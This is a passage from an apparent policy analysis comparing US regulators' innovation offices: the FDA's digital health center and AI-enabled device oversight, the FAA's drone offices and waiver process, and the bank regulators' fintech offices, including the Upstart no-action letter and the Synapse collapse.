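The digital health center also built the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, according to the agency's launch announcement. The list had 1,614 entries as of its September 2026 update. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 in radiology and 1,553 that came through the 510(k) route. None of the listed devices used generative AI. The FDA authorized 42 AI-enabled devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms and adds some devices long after authorizing them.

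*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covered 952 devices up to 2024, reports median review times of 134 days for 510(k)s, 264 for De Novo requests and 349 for premarket approvals. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025, and Innolitics gives 170.5 days for full 510(k) reviews that ended in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the rise comes from differences in what each source counted, since the Innolitics figure excludes the shorter "special" 510(k)s, which took a median of 29 days. The medians of 134, 142 and 170.5 days are all longer than the FDA's 90-day goal for 510(k)s, but that goal counts only days when the agency is working on the file.

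Recalls are the most direct evidence of the quality of the FDA's decisions. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, which gave 182 events. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error.

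About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the difference may be because many AI devices were so new that any recall had to be early. The early risk remained when the researchers estimated time to recall with a method that allows for short histories. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in the first year and 8.2 percent within five years.

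Lee and colleagues also compared devices by the evidence in their public FDA summaries. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clinical specialty and period of clearance. This association does not establish that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Some companies may have run tests that the summaries left out, and companies probably differ in how readily they recall a product. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which may reflect pressure to launch early, as the researchers suggest, or more thorough reporting. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

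Other researchers have measured the clinical evidence for AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the public record for 691 devices listed up to 2023. The record included details of a study for only 368 of them and cited a randomized trial for six. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the medical literature and followed trial registry links in FDA summaries for every AI device authorized by December 5, 2025. Lunde linked 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

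An automated search like this will miss some studies, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial of patient survival. But even if Lunde missed nine out of ten trials, most of the devices would still have no trials.

The digital health center could not have closed this gap by itself, because 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require such tests, or grant clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The center can recommend either change, but the FDA's leaders, and possibly Congress, would have to decide.

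### Departures and the center's present state

The digital health center had three leaders in 2025. Troy Tazbaz, the director and a former Oracle executive, returned to the company in January. Sonja Fulmer took over as acting head and left for the Mayo Clinic in the summer. Paulsen, who had been at the FDA for 15 years, then ran the center as acting deputy director until she left in December. Aguilar (2025) reported these moves in *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA*. GAO had found in December that the FDA had too few staff to oversee device recalls, so the agency was already short of people when it lost these leaders.

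Rick Abramson became director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence in February 2026 (Orr, 2026, *Radiologist Abramson Takes The Reins At Digital Health Center of Excellence*). Abramson is a radiologist and was previously chief medical officer at Annalise.ai, a company that makes AI for reading scans. His experience is relevant because three quarters of the listed devices are in radiology. The last two permanent directors have now both come from technology companies, and the FDA would have to compete with such companies to keep them. The agency made no announcement at first and confirmed the appointment only on background, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*.

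The leadership above Abramson has also been unstable. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective December 4. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would succeed Diamantas. During the year the agency also created or filled a more senior post relevant to this work, deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, according to RAPS in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

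The digital health center is still open, and the FDA continues to work in its field. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency chose the company in July 2026 for a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts selected devices from some requirements before sale while their makers collect data on patients through Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The FDA had struggled in Pre-Cert because it could not require companies to provide extra information, and TEMPO gives them a reason to provide it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices, nine months after the advisory committee had discussed their use in mental health. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities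 for fiscal 2027.

Expertise concentrated in one small center does look easier to lose, since a few resignations removed the center's whole leadership within a year. But spreading experts among the review offices would not have prevented departures. McMullen left at the same time as Paulsen to join Neuralink, the brain-implant company that McMullen's office had regulated. A review office without a director still has applications to review by set deadlines, so the agency has to replace the director or let a backlog build. The digital health center's advice has no such deadlines, and its absence is much harder to notice.

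The FDA authorized a record 335 AI devices in 2025, the year its digital health center lost its leaders, so product reviews evidently did not depend on those leaders. The decisions may not have been as good as before, and recalls of those devices may take years to appear.

A loss should appear first in policy work, but the evidence so far is weak. In January 2025, the month Tazbaz left, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, and IntuitionLabs' guide still described it as a draft 21 months later, in October 2026. The guidance on change control plans took 20 months to go from draft to final, and the digital health center had a permanent director for most of that time.

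The digital health center has some protection that FinHub lacked. Industry fees first funded the FDA's digital health unit, and they came with commitments to the companies that paid them. However, Congress has to renew the fee program every five years, and the next renewal is due in 2027. Change control plans are safer still, because they are in the statute and the ordinary review offices can authorize them regardless of who runs the digital health center.

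## The Federal Aviation Administration and drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), regulates civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Three of its divisions matter most for drones. The Aircraft Certification Service approves designs, Flight Standards decides who may fly and under what conditions, and the Air Traffic Organization manages the airspace. A drone can need permission from all three, under rules that mostly assume a pilot on board who can see and avoid other aircraft.

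The FAA opened its first central office for drones in 2006, twelve years before the SEC opened FinHub. It has since created two more, and the newest is at the top level of the agency. Throughout, the agency's divisions have kept most of the power to approve or refuse.

### Three offices in twenty years

| Office | Where it sat | Its role | What others decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Aircraft Program Office, 2006 | Inside the Aircraft Certification Service | Focal point for drone work in the FAA's safety divisions | A joint team from certification, Flight Standards and air traffic handled requests for test flights |
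| UAS Integration Office, 2012 | Inside Flight Standards at first; by 2023 alongside it in the Office of Aviation Safety | Coordinated drone work across the agency | Flight Standards approved operations, Aircraft Certification approved designs, and the Air Traffic Organization controlled access to the airspace |
| Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies, 2026 | At the top level of the agency | "Designated point" for bringing drones, air taxis and supersonic aircraft into the airspace | A separate organization handles certification and safety oversight, another runs air traffic, and a policy and legal office houses the rulemaking staff |

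(UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems, the FAA's term for drones and the equipment that controls them.)

The FAA (2006) told the Senate in July 2006 that the first office's purpose was to bring drones safely into the national airspace. *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), an FAA policy notice, lists the office's manager under the Aircraft Certification Service. A company that wanted to test a drone had to get an experimental certificate. According to an FAA policy update, a headquarters team of experts from the three divisions processed every request. GAO (2008) recommended an overarching body to coordinate work on drones, but Congress left it out of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012.

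That act instead gave the FAA 17 tasks on drones, including safely integrating them into the airspace by September 2015. In March 2012 the FAA appointed a senior executive to head a new UAS Integration Office, a "one-stop portal" for public and private users, according to the federal text in Blaisdell's *Excerpts from FAA, GAO and other federal documents governing UAS use*.

The DOT's inspector general examined the FAA's drone office in *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014). The office had brought drone specialists from aviation safety and air traffic into one team, but the FAA took well over a year to complete the internal agreement that defined their roles and gave administrative authority to the office's executive. The office had lost six people since November 2012 and estimated that it needed 20 more positions. Regional safety inspectors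 took drone assignments from the office but reported to regional managers in Flight Standards, who had other priorities for them. The inspectors did not inspect drone operations on site, partly because they lacked resources and clear guidance on their authority.

In 2013 a working group of outside experts recommended that the FAA place the UAS Integration Office higher, so that it would have more authority and better access to the other divisions. By 2023 the office had moved up beside Flight Standards. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganization in its history, which created the Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies. The new office ranks alongside the organizations that approve aircraft, run air traffic and write rules, but the announcement gave it a coordinating role and none of their powers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Reorg Puts AAM, Drones and BVLOS Under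 "Advanced Aviation Technologies" Office* pointed out that the announcement also left open what would happen to the UAS Integration Office.

### What it takes to fly

Under Part 107, which the FAA issued in June 2016, a business can fly a small drone without asking the agency about each flight. The pilot has to pass a knowledge test. The drone has to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay within sight, generally keep below 400 feet and give way to all other aircraft. Since 2021, pilots have also been able to fly at night and over people under certain conditions. Because the FAA made its safety decision when it wrote the rule, no division has to review each flight.

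Near many airports the pilot also needs an airspace authorization, and the FAA has automated much of the process through a system called LAANC. The pilot enters a place, time and height in an app, and the system checks them against maps that already show the heights the FAA considers safe. A request within those limits usually gets an answer almost immediately. The Air Traffic Organization still decides who may enter the airspace, but it now makes most of that decision before the pilot applies.

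A power company that wants one drone to inspect 20 miles of line has a much harder task, because the drone will fly out of the pilot's sight. The company needs a waiver, which is permission to depart from a particular rule. GAO's *Drones* (2023) describes the process:

1. The company describes the flight, its location and its procedures, analyzes the hazards, and explains how the drone will avoid other aircraft.
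2. Flight Standards reviews the application and may consult drone specialists in other offices.
3. The Air Traffic Organization takes part in some waiver reviews. It also handles the separate authorization that the company needs if the line crosses controlled airspace.
4. If the flight involves new hazards, the FAA carries out a formal safety assessment. Its policy names the office with primary responsibility and lists others that may take part, but does not specify when to consult them or how much input they have.

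To deliver parcels for other people instead, the company would also need an air carrier certificate. The rules for that certificate date from before delivery drones, so each applicant first has to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for a drone, such as carrying the flight manuals on board. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests and certified four companies. Some drones also need a type certificate from Aircraft Certification. One industry representative complained that this takes three to five years, by which time the equipment can be out of date.

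Two companies received conflicting answers from the FAA. The first already had a waiver to fly a large drone beyond the pilot's sight when the FAA told it that it could no longer use that drone for the operation and should reapply through a different process. A day later, officials advised it not to reapply because another office would reject the request. When GAO interviewed the company, the drone had been on the ground for several months. One office told the second company that its waiver would be approved, and a different office later said it would not.

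In fiscal years 2019 to 2021 the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers of all kinds. It approved about 20 percent and denied about 63 percent, and applicants withdrew or canceled most of the rest. FAA officials attributed most denials to incomplete applications. Unclear instructions may have contributed, since nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed thought the FAA had not made clear what would satisfy it.

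Waivers were likely to take longer than routine Part 107 flights because they cover riskier cases. But the FAA could have reviewed common types of waiver flight in advance, as it did with routine ones. Two of its advisory committees suggested standard scenarios, in which an operator who met a published set of conditions could expect approval. FAA officials said in February 2021 that they were open to the idea and later acknowledged that it could streamline reviews, but by January 2023 the agency had taken no steps toward it. Officials told GAO that the law limits how far they can standardize waivers, because a waiver is by nature an exception. They also thought the applicant, not the agency, should have to show that a flight is safe.

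### What the reviewers found

GAO's audit ran from April 2021 to January 2023. Ten of the 15 industry representatives had received conflicting information or opinions from different FAA offices, and eight thought the number of offices involved slowed decisions. One described a "never-ending loop" of feedback, in which each office kept its own timetable and nobody had authority over the whole application. GAO chose the 15 partly because they had taken part in FAA pilot programs and committees, so they do not represent all drone operators, and companies that want approvals have an interest in criticizing the process. But FAA officials also conceded that the process was complex and hard to follow.

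The FAA had received similar criticism in 2014, when the inspector general made 11 recommendations, including one for a way to verify that the UAS Integration Office, the other divisions and the field inspectors were coordinating effectively. The FAA agreed with all 11 and asked the inspector general to close the coordination recommendation immediately, because it planned to add items to the agendas of its regular drone meetings. The inspector general asked for more evidence and did not close the recommendation until July 2017, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's tracking list.

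The problem persisted. The FAA's Integration Pilot Program, in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies, ran from 2017 to 2020 and included more than 21,000 flights. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the program had made some progress but that staff turnover and poor coordination across FAA divisions had frustrated participants. The FAA agreed to all six new recommendations. It formed a team from three divisions to improve the exemption process and began evaluating its recurring drone meetings. The earlier recommendation had been closed for more than four years by then, so closing a recommendation is weak evidence that an agency has solved the underlying problem.

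*Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2018), a report by a National Academies committee, concluded that "fear of making a mistake" made the FAA too cautious about drones. Staff could reasonably believe that approving a new risk, even a tiny one, would endanger their careers, while nobody punished them for refusing a useful flight. The FAA also kept asking applicants for more data, which they could gather only by making the flights it would not approve. As an example of the harm, the committee cited the agency's refusal to let a large surveillance drone fly over the area Hurricane Katrina had devastated in 2005.

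The National Academies committee also criticized how the FAA assessed risk. Panels of experts rated the likelihood and severity of each hazard on scales such as low, medium and high, so different reviewers could reach different answers about the same flight. The committee found that the process relied on many cross-agency panels, took too long and gave applicants no clear criteria. FAA executives spoke of matching scrutiny to risk, but people inside and outside the agency told the committee that approvals did not work that way.

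It mostly recommended changes to who makes decisions and how. Staff would start by asking "How can we approve this?", and one executive would have final authority over each decision and be accountable for it. Panel members would have a time limit, and anyone who voted no would explain how the applicant could win approval. GAO's interviews suggest that the FAA had not put these recommendations into practice by 2022.

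GAO's other main criticism was that the FAA had no overall strategy. In February 2022 the FAA had sent Congress its *UAS Comprehensive Plan and Program Alignment* (2022), which described a strategy for learning from its drone programs and avoiding duplication. GAO checked the planning documents that the FAA actually used against seven elements of a comprehensive strategy. The documents partly covered four: a definition of the problem, a list of activities with some milestones, a division of responsibilities, and an account of outside factors. They had no mission statement, agency-wide goals or estimate of resources. The FAA was drafting a new strategy, but had postponed it from February 2022 to June, then to September, and then to 2023.

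The DOT accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO reports that by March 2026 the FAA had carried out one:

| Recommendation | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a strategy with all seven elements | Open; the DOT was reviewing a revised draft |
| Explain the requirements for approval and the internal review process | Open; the FAA had published a video and guiding questions, but nothing on how its offices divide the review |
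| Create a formal process for learning from drone programs | Done in April 2024 |
| Use that process | Open; the FAA collected lessons that applicants sent in, but did not analyze its own waiver reviews |

The FAA has since published a strategy, *Drone Normalization* (2026), which has two of the three missing elements: a mission statement and a set of goals for 2026 to 2030. It still has no estimate of costs or staffing, and the FAA promises only to shift existing resources. It includes a timeline but no performance measures. The omissions may be deliberate, since officials told GAO in 2022 that such details belonged in the business plans of individual offices. That approach is weak because several offices have to deliver the same goals, and their plans did not always match in the past.

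### Why it took so long

The main obstacle to an earlier general FAA rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was technical. Without a pilot on board to look for other aircraft, a drone needs equipment to detect and avoid them. In 2014, experts interviewed by the inspector general called this the most pressing technical obstacle, and an advisory committee had already spent nine years without agreeing on performance standards for drones. FAA officials told GAO for its 2023 audit that a rule would not be feasible until industry developed a standard for the equipment, which also had to be small and light enough for a small drone.

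This explanation has become less convincing over time. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) counts more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight by December 2025. Most relied on a receiver for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position. The receivers work well but cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast, which include many gliders and balloons, some crop dusters and some helicopters. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can find these aircraft, but they add weight and cost. The FAA's proposed rule would address part of the problem by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast to yield to drones in many places. So the obstacle was partly a political choice between drone operators and private pilots, and the agency could have put that choice to the public earlier.

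The FAA's structure explains the conflicting answers and probably much of the time that individual waivers took, but a better-organized agency would still have had to solve the detection problem. Poor organization also slowed learning. The FAA ended the Integration Pilot Program in October 2020 but did not publish its final report until December 2021. The outside committee drafting recommendations for the new rule never received the report, so it could not use the lessons of the agency's largest experiment. Officials blamed a long review that involved people outside the FAA. The waiver database also had no searchable field for identifying the complex flights from which the agency had most to learn.

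The effect of the safety culture is harder to separate from that of the structure. A panel on which any member can cause delay and nobody is responsible for the outcome would encourage caution even among bold officials. The committee relied mostly on what people told it and had few measurements. The FAA also had reason to be careful, since the same approach had helped produce what the committee called an impressive level of aviation safety. Officials at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said it had opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and late 2024, five of them involving collisions with crewed aircraft. The low number could mean that drones pose little danger or that the FAA's restrictions worked.

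Congress set deadlines to speed up the FAA's work, but the agency missed most of them. By mid-2014 it had completed nine of the 17 tasks in the 2012 act, most of them late. The rule for small drones was due in August 2014, and the FAA issued it in June 2016. Officials attributed much of that delay to privacy concerns, which Congress also told them to study in 2014. The deadline for full integration was never realistic, and it may have done some harm by pushing the agency to produce plans and roadmaps before it had set priorities. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 required a proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight by September 2024. The FAA published it in August 2025, two months after an executive order called for faster drone rules. Presidential pressure probably helped, but officials had been working on the proposal since at least 2022.

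### Part 108 and the newest office

The proposal, known as Part 108, would replace individual waivers with standing requirements for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, as Part 107 did for simpler flights. It would give a drone that broadcasts its position the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not, except near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots' groups criticized these provisions, arguing that drones should be able to detect every aircraft. The US Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association had told the FAA in 2022 that its pilots could not yield to fast drones they can barely see. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the provisions to public comment.

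The FAA has not yet issued the final Part 108 rule. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the rule since July 10, 2026, and the legal deadline is December 7. The review was still under way on December 3, so the latest delay comes from outside the FAA.

The Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies has had little time to change anything. The FAA published the Part 108 proposal five months before it announced the office, and the agency's rulemaking staff work outside the office. Jessica Jones, who became the office's executive director in February 2026, told Business Aviation Insider in *FAA's New Chief of Advanced Aviation Tech Reveals What's Next* that her priorities were "cutting the red tape" and collaboration. The most concrete work she described was a pilot program for air taxis and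 similar electric aircraft, with eight projects across 26 states. The participants had signed their basic agreements, and Jones expected the first demonstrations before the end of 2026. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA will test drone operations at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. These tests continue BEYOND, the successor to the Integration Pilot Program.

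The FAA has also made a second office responsible for drones. *Drone Normalization* assigns "overall responsibility" for managing them to the Emerging Technologies Division, which the agency set up within Flight Standards earlier this decade. It does not mention the Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies. The two roles may be compatible, with the division overseeing today's drones while the top-level office works on what comes next. But the FAA has not explained how the roles fit together, and companies that have received conflicting answers from its offices have reason to want an explanation.

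The division may matter more. It belongs to the part of the FAA that approves flights, which makes it closer to a specialist unit than any of the three central offices. The FAA is centralizing its drone oversight staff there and plans to create a specialized inspector workforce for drones, which could end the 2014 arrangement in which regional inspectors answered to two sets of managers. The agency has also begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers, as the 2025 executive order required, and says this makes reviews faster and less labor-intensive. Its strategy gives no figures for the time saved or for how accurate the reviews are.

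## The US bank and consumer-finance regulators' innovation offices

An American bank's federal supervisor depends mainly on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises state banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state banks and insures deposits. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) regulates and insures member-owned credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and some nonbank companies, for compliance with consumer law.

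During the 2010s, all five regulators had to deal with companies that offered loans, payments or accounts through an app, often in partnership with a bank. The CFPB, OCC, FDIC and NCUA each opened an office for this work at some point. We can compare their responses only roughly, because the agencies oversee different firms under different laws.

| Agency | First office | Position in 2023 | Latest evidence |
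|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Project Catalyst, 2012; Office of Innovation, 2018 | Office of Competition and Innovation (from May 2022), inside the division for research, market monitoring and rules | April 2025: work on the auditors' recommendations paused |
| OCC | Office of Innovation, 2016 | Office of Financial Technology (from March 2023), inside the department for supervision policy | 2026: open, and still the central contact point |
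| FDIC | FDITECH, 2019 | A branch of the information technology division, with no outreach mission since January 2023 | May 2025: the agency had identified technology jobs it needed |
| NCUA | Office of Financial Technology and ACCESS, January 2023 | Under the executive director | January 2026: the published leadership list names no head for it |

### Four offices, four directions

The offices were small, with eight staff each at the CFPB and the OCC in May 2023. Like FinHub, they could advise but had no power to examine a bank or change a rule. When a bank wanted to know whether it could lawfully offer a crypto service, the OCC's chief counsel issued the answer with help from the innovation staff. According to Banking Exchange's *OCC innovation office builds fintech dialog*, the OCC consulted the staff of the CFPB's Project Catalyst when it designed its "office hours", at which firms could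 talk to the agency informally.

Of these regulators, the CFPB changed its approach the most. Its director, Rohit Chopra, told GAO in 2023 that a review of the 2018 office had found it poorly integrated with the staff who monitored markets and wrote rules. He said that companies had used its firm-specific exemptions to suggest that the CFPB endorsed them, and that the office had no meaningful effect on how many new companies entered the market. The CFPB moved the office from the director's office to the rule-writing division. The SEC had moved FinHub in the other direction in 2020, from a division to a stand-alone office. The CFPB also began embedding technologists in its supervision and enforcement teams in 2022.

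The FDIC went further and stopped using a central office for outreach to industry. It kept FDITECH to build tools for the agency itself. At about the same time, it appointed the head of a new Emerging Technology Section and created positions there for specialists to support its own staff on digital assets, AI and banks' partnerships with fintech companies.

The OCC expanded its office instead. In 2019 it had proposed a pilot program for small tests of new products but never launched it. The 2023 office took on more work on nonbank companies that partner with banks. The NCUA, which had never had such an office, opened one that combined fintech advice, ideas for virtual examinations and a program to bring financial services to underserved communities. It had trouble finding a director and hired a recruitment firm.

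The agencies probably differed because they had learned different lessons from their earlier offices, or had no earlier office to learn from. Party politics cannot explain the differences, since the Biden administration had chosen the leaders of all four agencies. None of the agencies had measurements that could have shown which lesson was right.

### An audit with no completed recommendations

GAO's September 2023 audit of these regulators found that few job descriptions asked for fintech knowledge. In its focus groups, 21 of 46 examiners without management duties said they understood blockchain or similar shared ledgers, compared with two of 17 examination managers. The samples are small and the answers self-reported, but the gap suggests that some examiners knew more about the technology than the people reviewing their work.

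Some agencies doubted that the skills data they lacked would be worth collecting. The Federal Reserve had surveyed its examiners' skills every year until 2018, then stopped because nobody was using the results. OCC officials thought that new technology would make a survey outdated before they finished their two-year cycle of setting standards and measuring skills. These are reasonable objections to a large skills inventory, but weaker reasons for not identifying the skills an agency needs, which no agency had done either.

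The audit found no performance goals or measures aimed at the three innovation offices' key activities. The CFPB's 2018 office had counted the applications it received, processed and granted, which shows how busy it was. The OCC's office had no goals. The NCUA cited agency-wide targets that it considered relevant to its new office, such as chartering at least four credit unions in a year, though a fintech adviser has little influence over that number.

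The 11 industry participants GAO interviewed, seven trade associations and four fintech companies, were mostly positive about their contact with the agencies, and most wanted more of it. Three said that unclear rules were holding back innovation. Because these are industry views, they help show whether the offices were useful to firms, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone caught harm to customers.

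GAO made 12 recommendations: five on workforce planning, three on goals for the innovation offices and four on measuring the agencies' own supervisory technology. GAO's tracking page, whose latest entry is from November 2025, lists all 12 as open:

- **CFPB:** the agency reported in April 2025 that work on its three was on hold until its new leaders set their agenda.
- **OCC:** officials were still planning their response in July 2025.
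- **FDIC:** the agency had identified technology positions it needed, but had not documented a review of its staff's skills.
- **NCUA:** the agency had written a workforce plan for its fintech office and was still working on performance measures.
- **Federal Reserve:** officials had submitted an assessment of skill gaps in one supervision program.

The SEC carried out all three fintech recommendations from its audit by July 2024 and closed its innovation office, FinHub, the following year. The OCC was still planning how to carry out its recommendations in mid-2025, and its office remains open. Following an audit's advice on managing an innovation office evidently has little effect on whether the office survives.

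### The no-action letter to Upstart

A no-action letter was the most valuable thing a firm could get from the CFPB's innovation staff. The CFPB issued its first in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart's model used applicants' education and work history, along with ordinary credit data, to predict whether they would repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Because education is correlated with race, a model that uses education could disadvantage minority applicants even if race is not an input.

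CFPB staff wrote that they had no present intention to recommend enforcement or supervisory action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its use of its lending model. The letter covered only Upstart and the facts the company had described, and it did not bind the CFPB. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending and its compliance with fair-lending law.

In August 2019 the CFPB published some of the results Upstart had reported from comparing its model with one that used only traditional data. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. The CFPB saw no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis.

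This was more evidence than most innovation schemes produce, but Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the choice of baseline matters. A new model can approve more people in every group than the old one and still approve one group far less often than another. After criticism from an advocacy group, Upstart accepted the law firm Relman Colfax as an outside monitor. In reports published between 2021 and 2024, the firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white applicants, a gap that the CFPB's published figures did not show. Such a gap can be legal if the model serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory model would serve it as well.

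In November 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a second letter, with a three-year term, under a 2019 policy that offered firms more protection. Subject to certain limits, the CFPB itself would not bring an enforcement or supervisory action over the specified part of the product. In spring 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the letter rather than wait. The CFPB terminated it that June. The FDA had the same difficulty with AI devices, because makers wanted to keep changing them after it had approved one version.

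In September 2022 the CFPB rescinded its no-action letter policy and its Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which gave approved firms protection from liability. It concluded that neither had advanced innovation that benefits consumers, and that they were not transparent or open enough to outside participation. Officials also told GAO that an approval could give one firm an advantage over its competitors, and that some firms had exaggerated what the CFPB had approved. These are good reasons to distrust letters for single firms, but the officials knew of no formal evaluation of whether either policy had worked, so the CFPB had little evidence for either running or ending them.

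Industry opinion was mixed too. Three of GAO's 11 industry participants considered sandboxes or no-action letters useful, and one called their cancellation a step backward. Another said some firms in the sandbox had struggled to get feedback or worried that regulators would later use what they learned against them.

Meanwhile, the CFPB's lawyers had addressed part of the same subject in a May 2022 circular, which stated that lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to explain easily. Such a circular applies to every lender, including Upstart's competitors, and a firm cannot advertise it as an endorsement, but the CFPB gets no data in return. In January 2025, shortly before Chopra's departure, the agency issued revised versions of both policies.

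### The collapse of Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies connected fintech apps to banks. A customer opened an account in an app, and the money went to one of several partner banks, which pooled it with other customers' money. Synapse kept the ledger showing how much belonged to each person. This let a small app offer accounts without becoming a bank, but the banks depended on Synapse's records to know whose money they held.

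Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May it cut off its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, from its system, and Evolve froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall, because it pays only when a bank fails and none of the partner banks had failed.

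Synapse's partner banks had different supervisors. The Federal Reserve and Arkansas's bank regulator supervised Evolve, the FDIC and Tennessee's bank regulator supervised Lineage Bank, and the OCC supervised AMG National Trust. Synapse had no bank charter, so no agency routinely examined it as a company. Some bank regulators could still examine the work it did for banks, and in April 2022 the CFPB had announced that it would begin using a dormant power to supervise nonbank companies that pose risks to consumers. There is no public sign that the CFPB used this power on Synapse before the collapse.

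Examiners found some of the problems in time. In 2023 Federal Reserve examiners found that Evolve had no effective system for managing the risks of its fintech partnerships, and in January 2024 the FDIC issued an order against Lineage that also concerned its control of fintech partners. But the Federal Reserve's order against Evolve became public only in June 2024, after customers had lost access to their money. The findings also concerned each bank's own controls, whereas discovering the shortfall would have required comparing Synapse's ledger with the balances at all of its partner banks, which had different supervisors.

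Nothing in the public record suggests that an innovation office spotted the problem or helped contain it. The FDIC had ended FDITECH's outreach 15 months before the bankruptcy. The OCC's new office was responsible for studying this kind of partnership, but the OCC supervised only one of the three banks named above and had paused its outreach events. Even a well-informed office could only have passed on a warning. That warning might still have been useful, since such offices talk to companies that bank examiners rarely visit, and a basic question about who kept the customer records would have exposed the risk.

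McWilliams was chairman of the FDIC when it opened FDITECH in 2019. Five years later, as trustee in Synapse's bankruptcy, she had to reconstruct records. No regulator had required the banks to keep those records in a form they could use without Synapse.

The Federal Reserve had the structure best suited to the problem, although it had no single innovation office. It set up a fintech supervision program in 2021 and replaced it in August 2023 with the Novel Activities Supervision Program, whose scope included complex partnerships in which nonbanks deliver financial services. The program supported the supervision of particular banks, so it was much closer to examinations than an innovation office is. Synapse went bankrupt eight months after the program started, so the bankruptcy is a poor test of the design. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would end the program and return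 the work to its ordinary supervisors.

The agencies had already issued joint guidance in June 2023 telling banks to manage such partners carefully. They followed it with a guide for small banks on May 3, 2024, about a week before the accounts froze, and a reminder in July of the risks of holding deposits through third parties, according to the OCC's list of notices. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule requiring banks to keep accurate records of who owns the money in pooled accounts. The proposal addressed the main weakness directly, but the FDIC made it only in response to a failure. The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025 over its poor records and settled for a $1 penalty, which made it possible for customers to receive money from the agency's fund for victims.

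### The offices since 2025

The CFPB's office has the least certain future because the whole agency's future is in doubt. In April 2025, the agency's new leaders sent layoff notices to most of the staff, and the layoffs were challenged in court.

The OCC's office has been the most durable, although its activity has varied with the agency's leadership. After the 2023 pause, OCC staff offered one-on-one meetings in San Francisco in May 2024 (OCC, 2024) and held virtual ones a year later (OCC, 2025). The agency's fintech page still describes the office as the central point of contact and lists notices up to June 2026, the most recent on the law governing stablecoins (crypto tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value).

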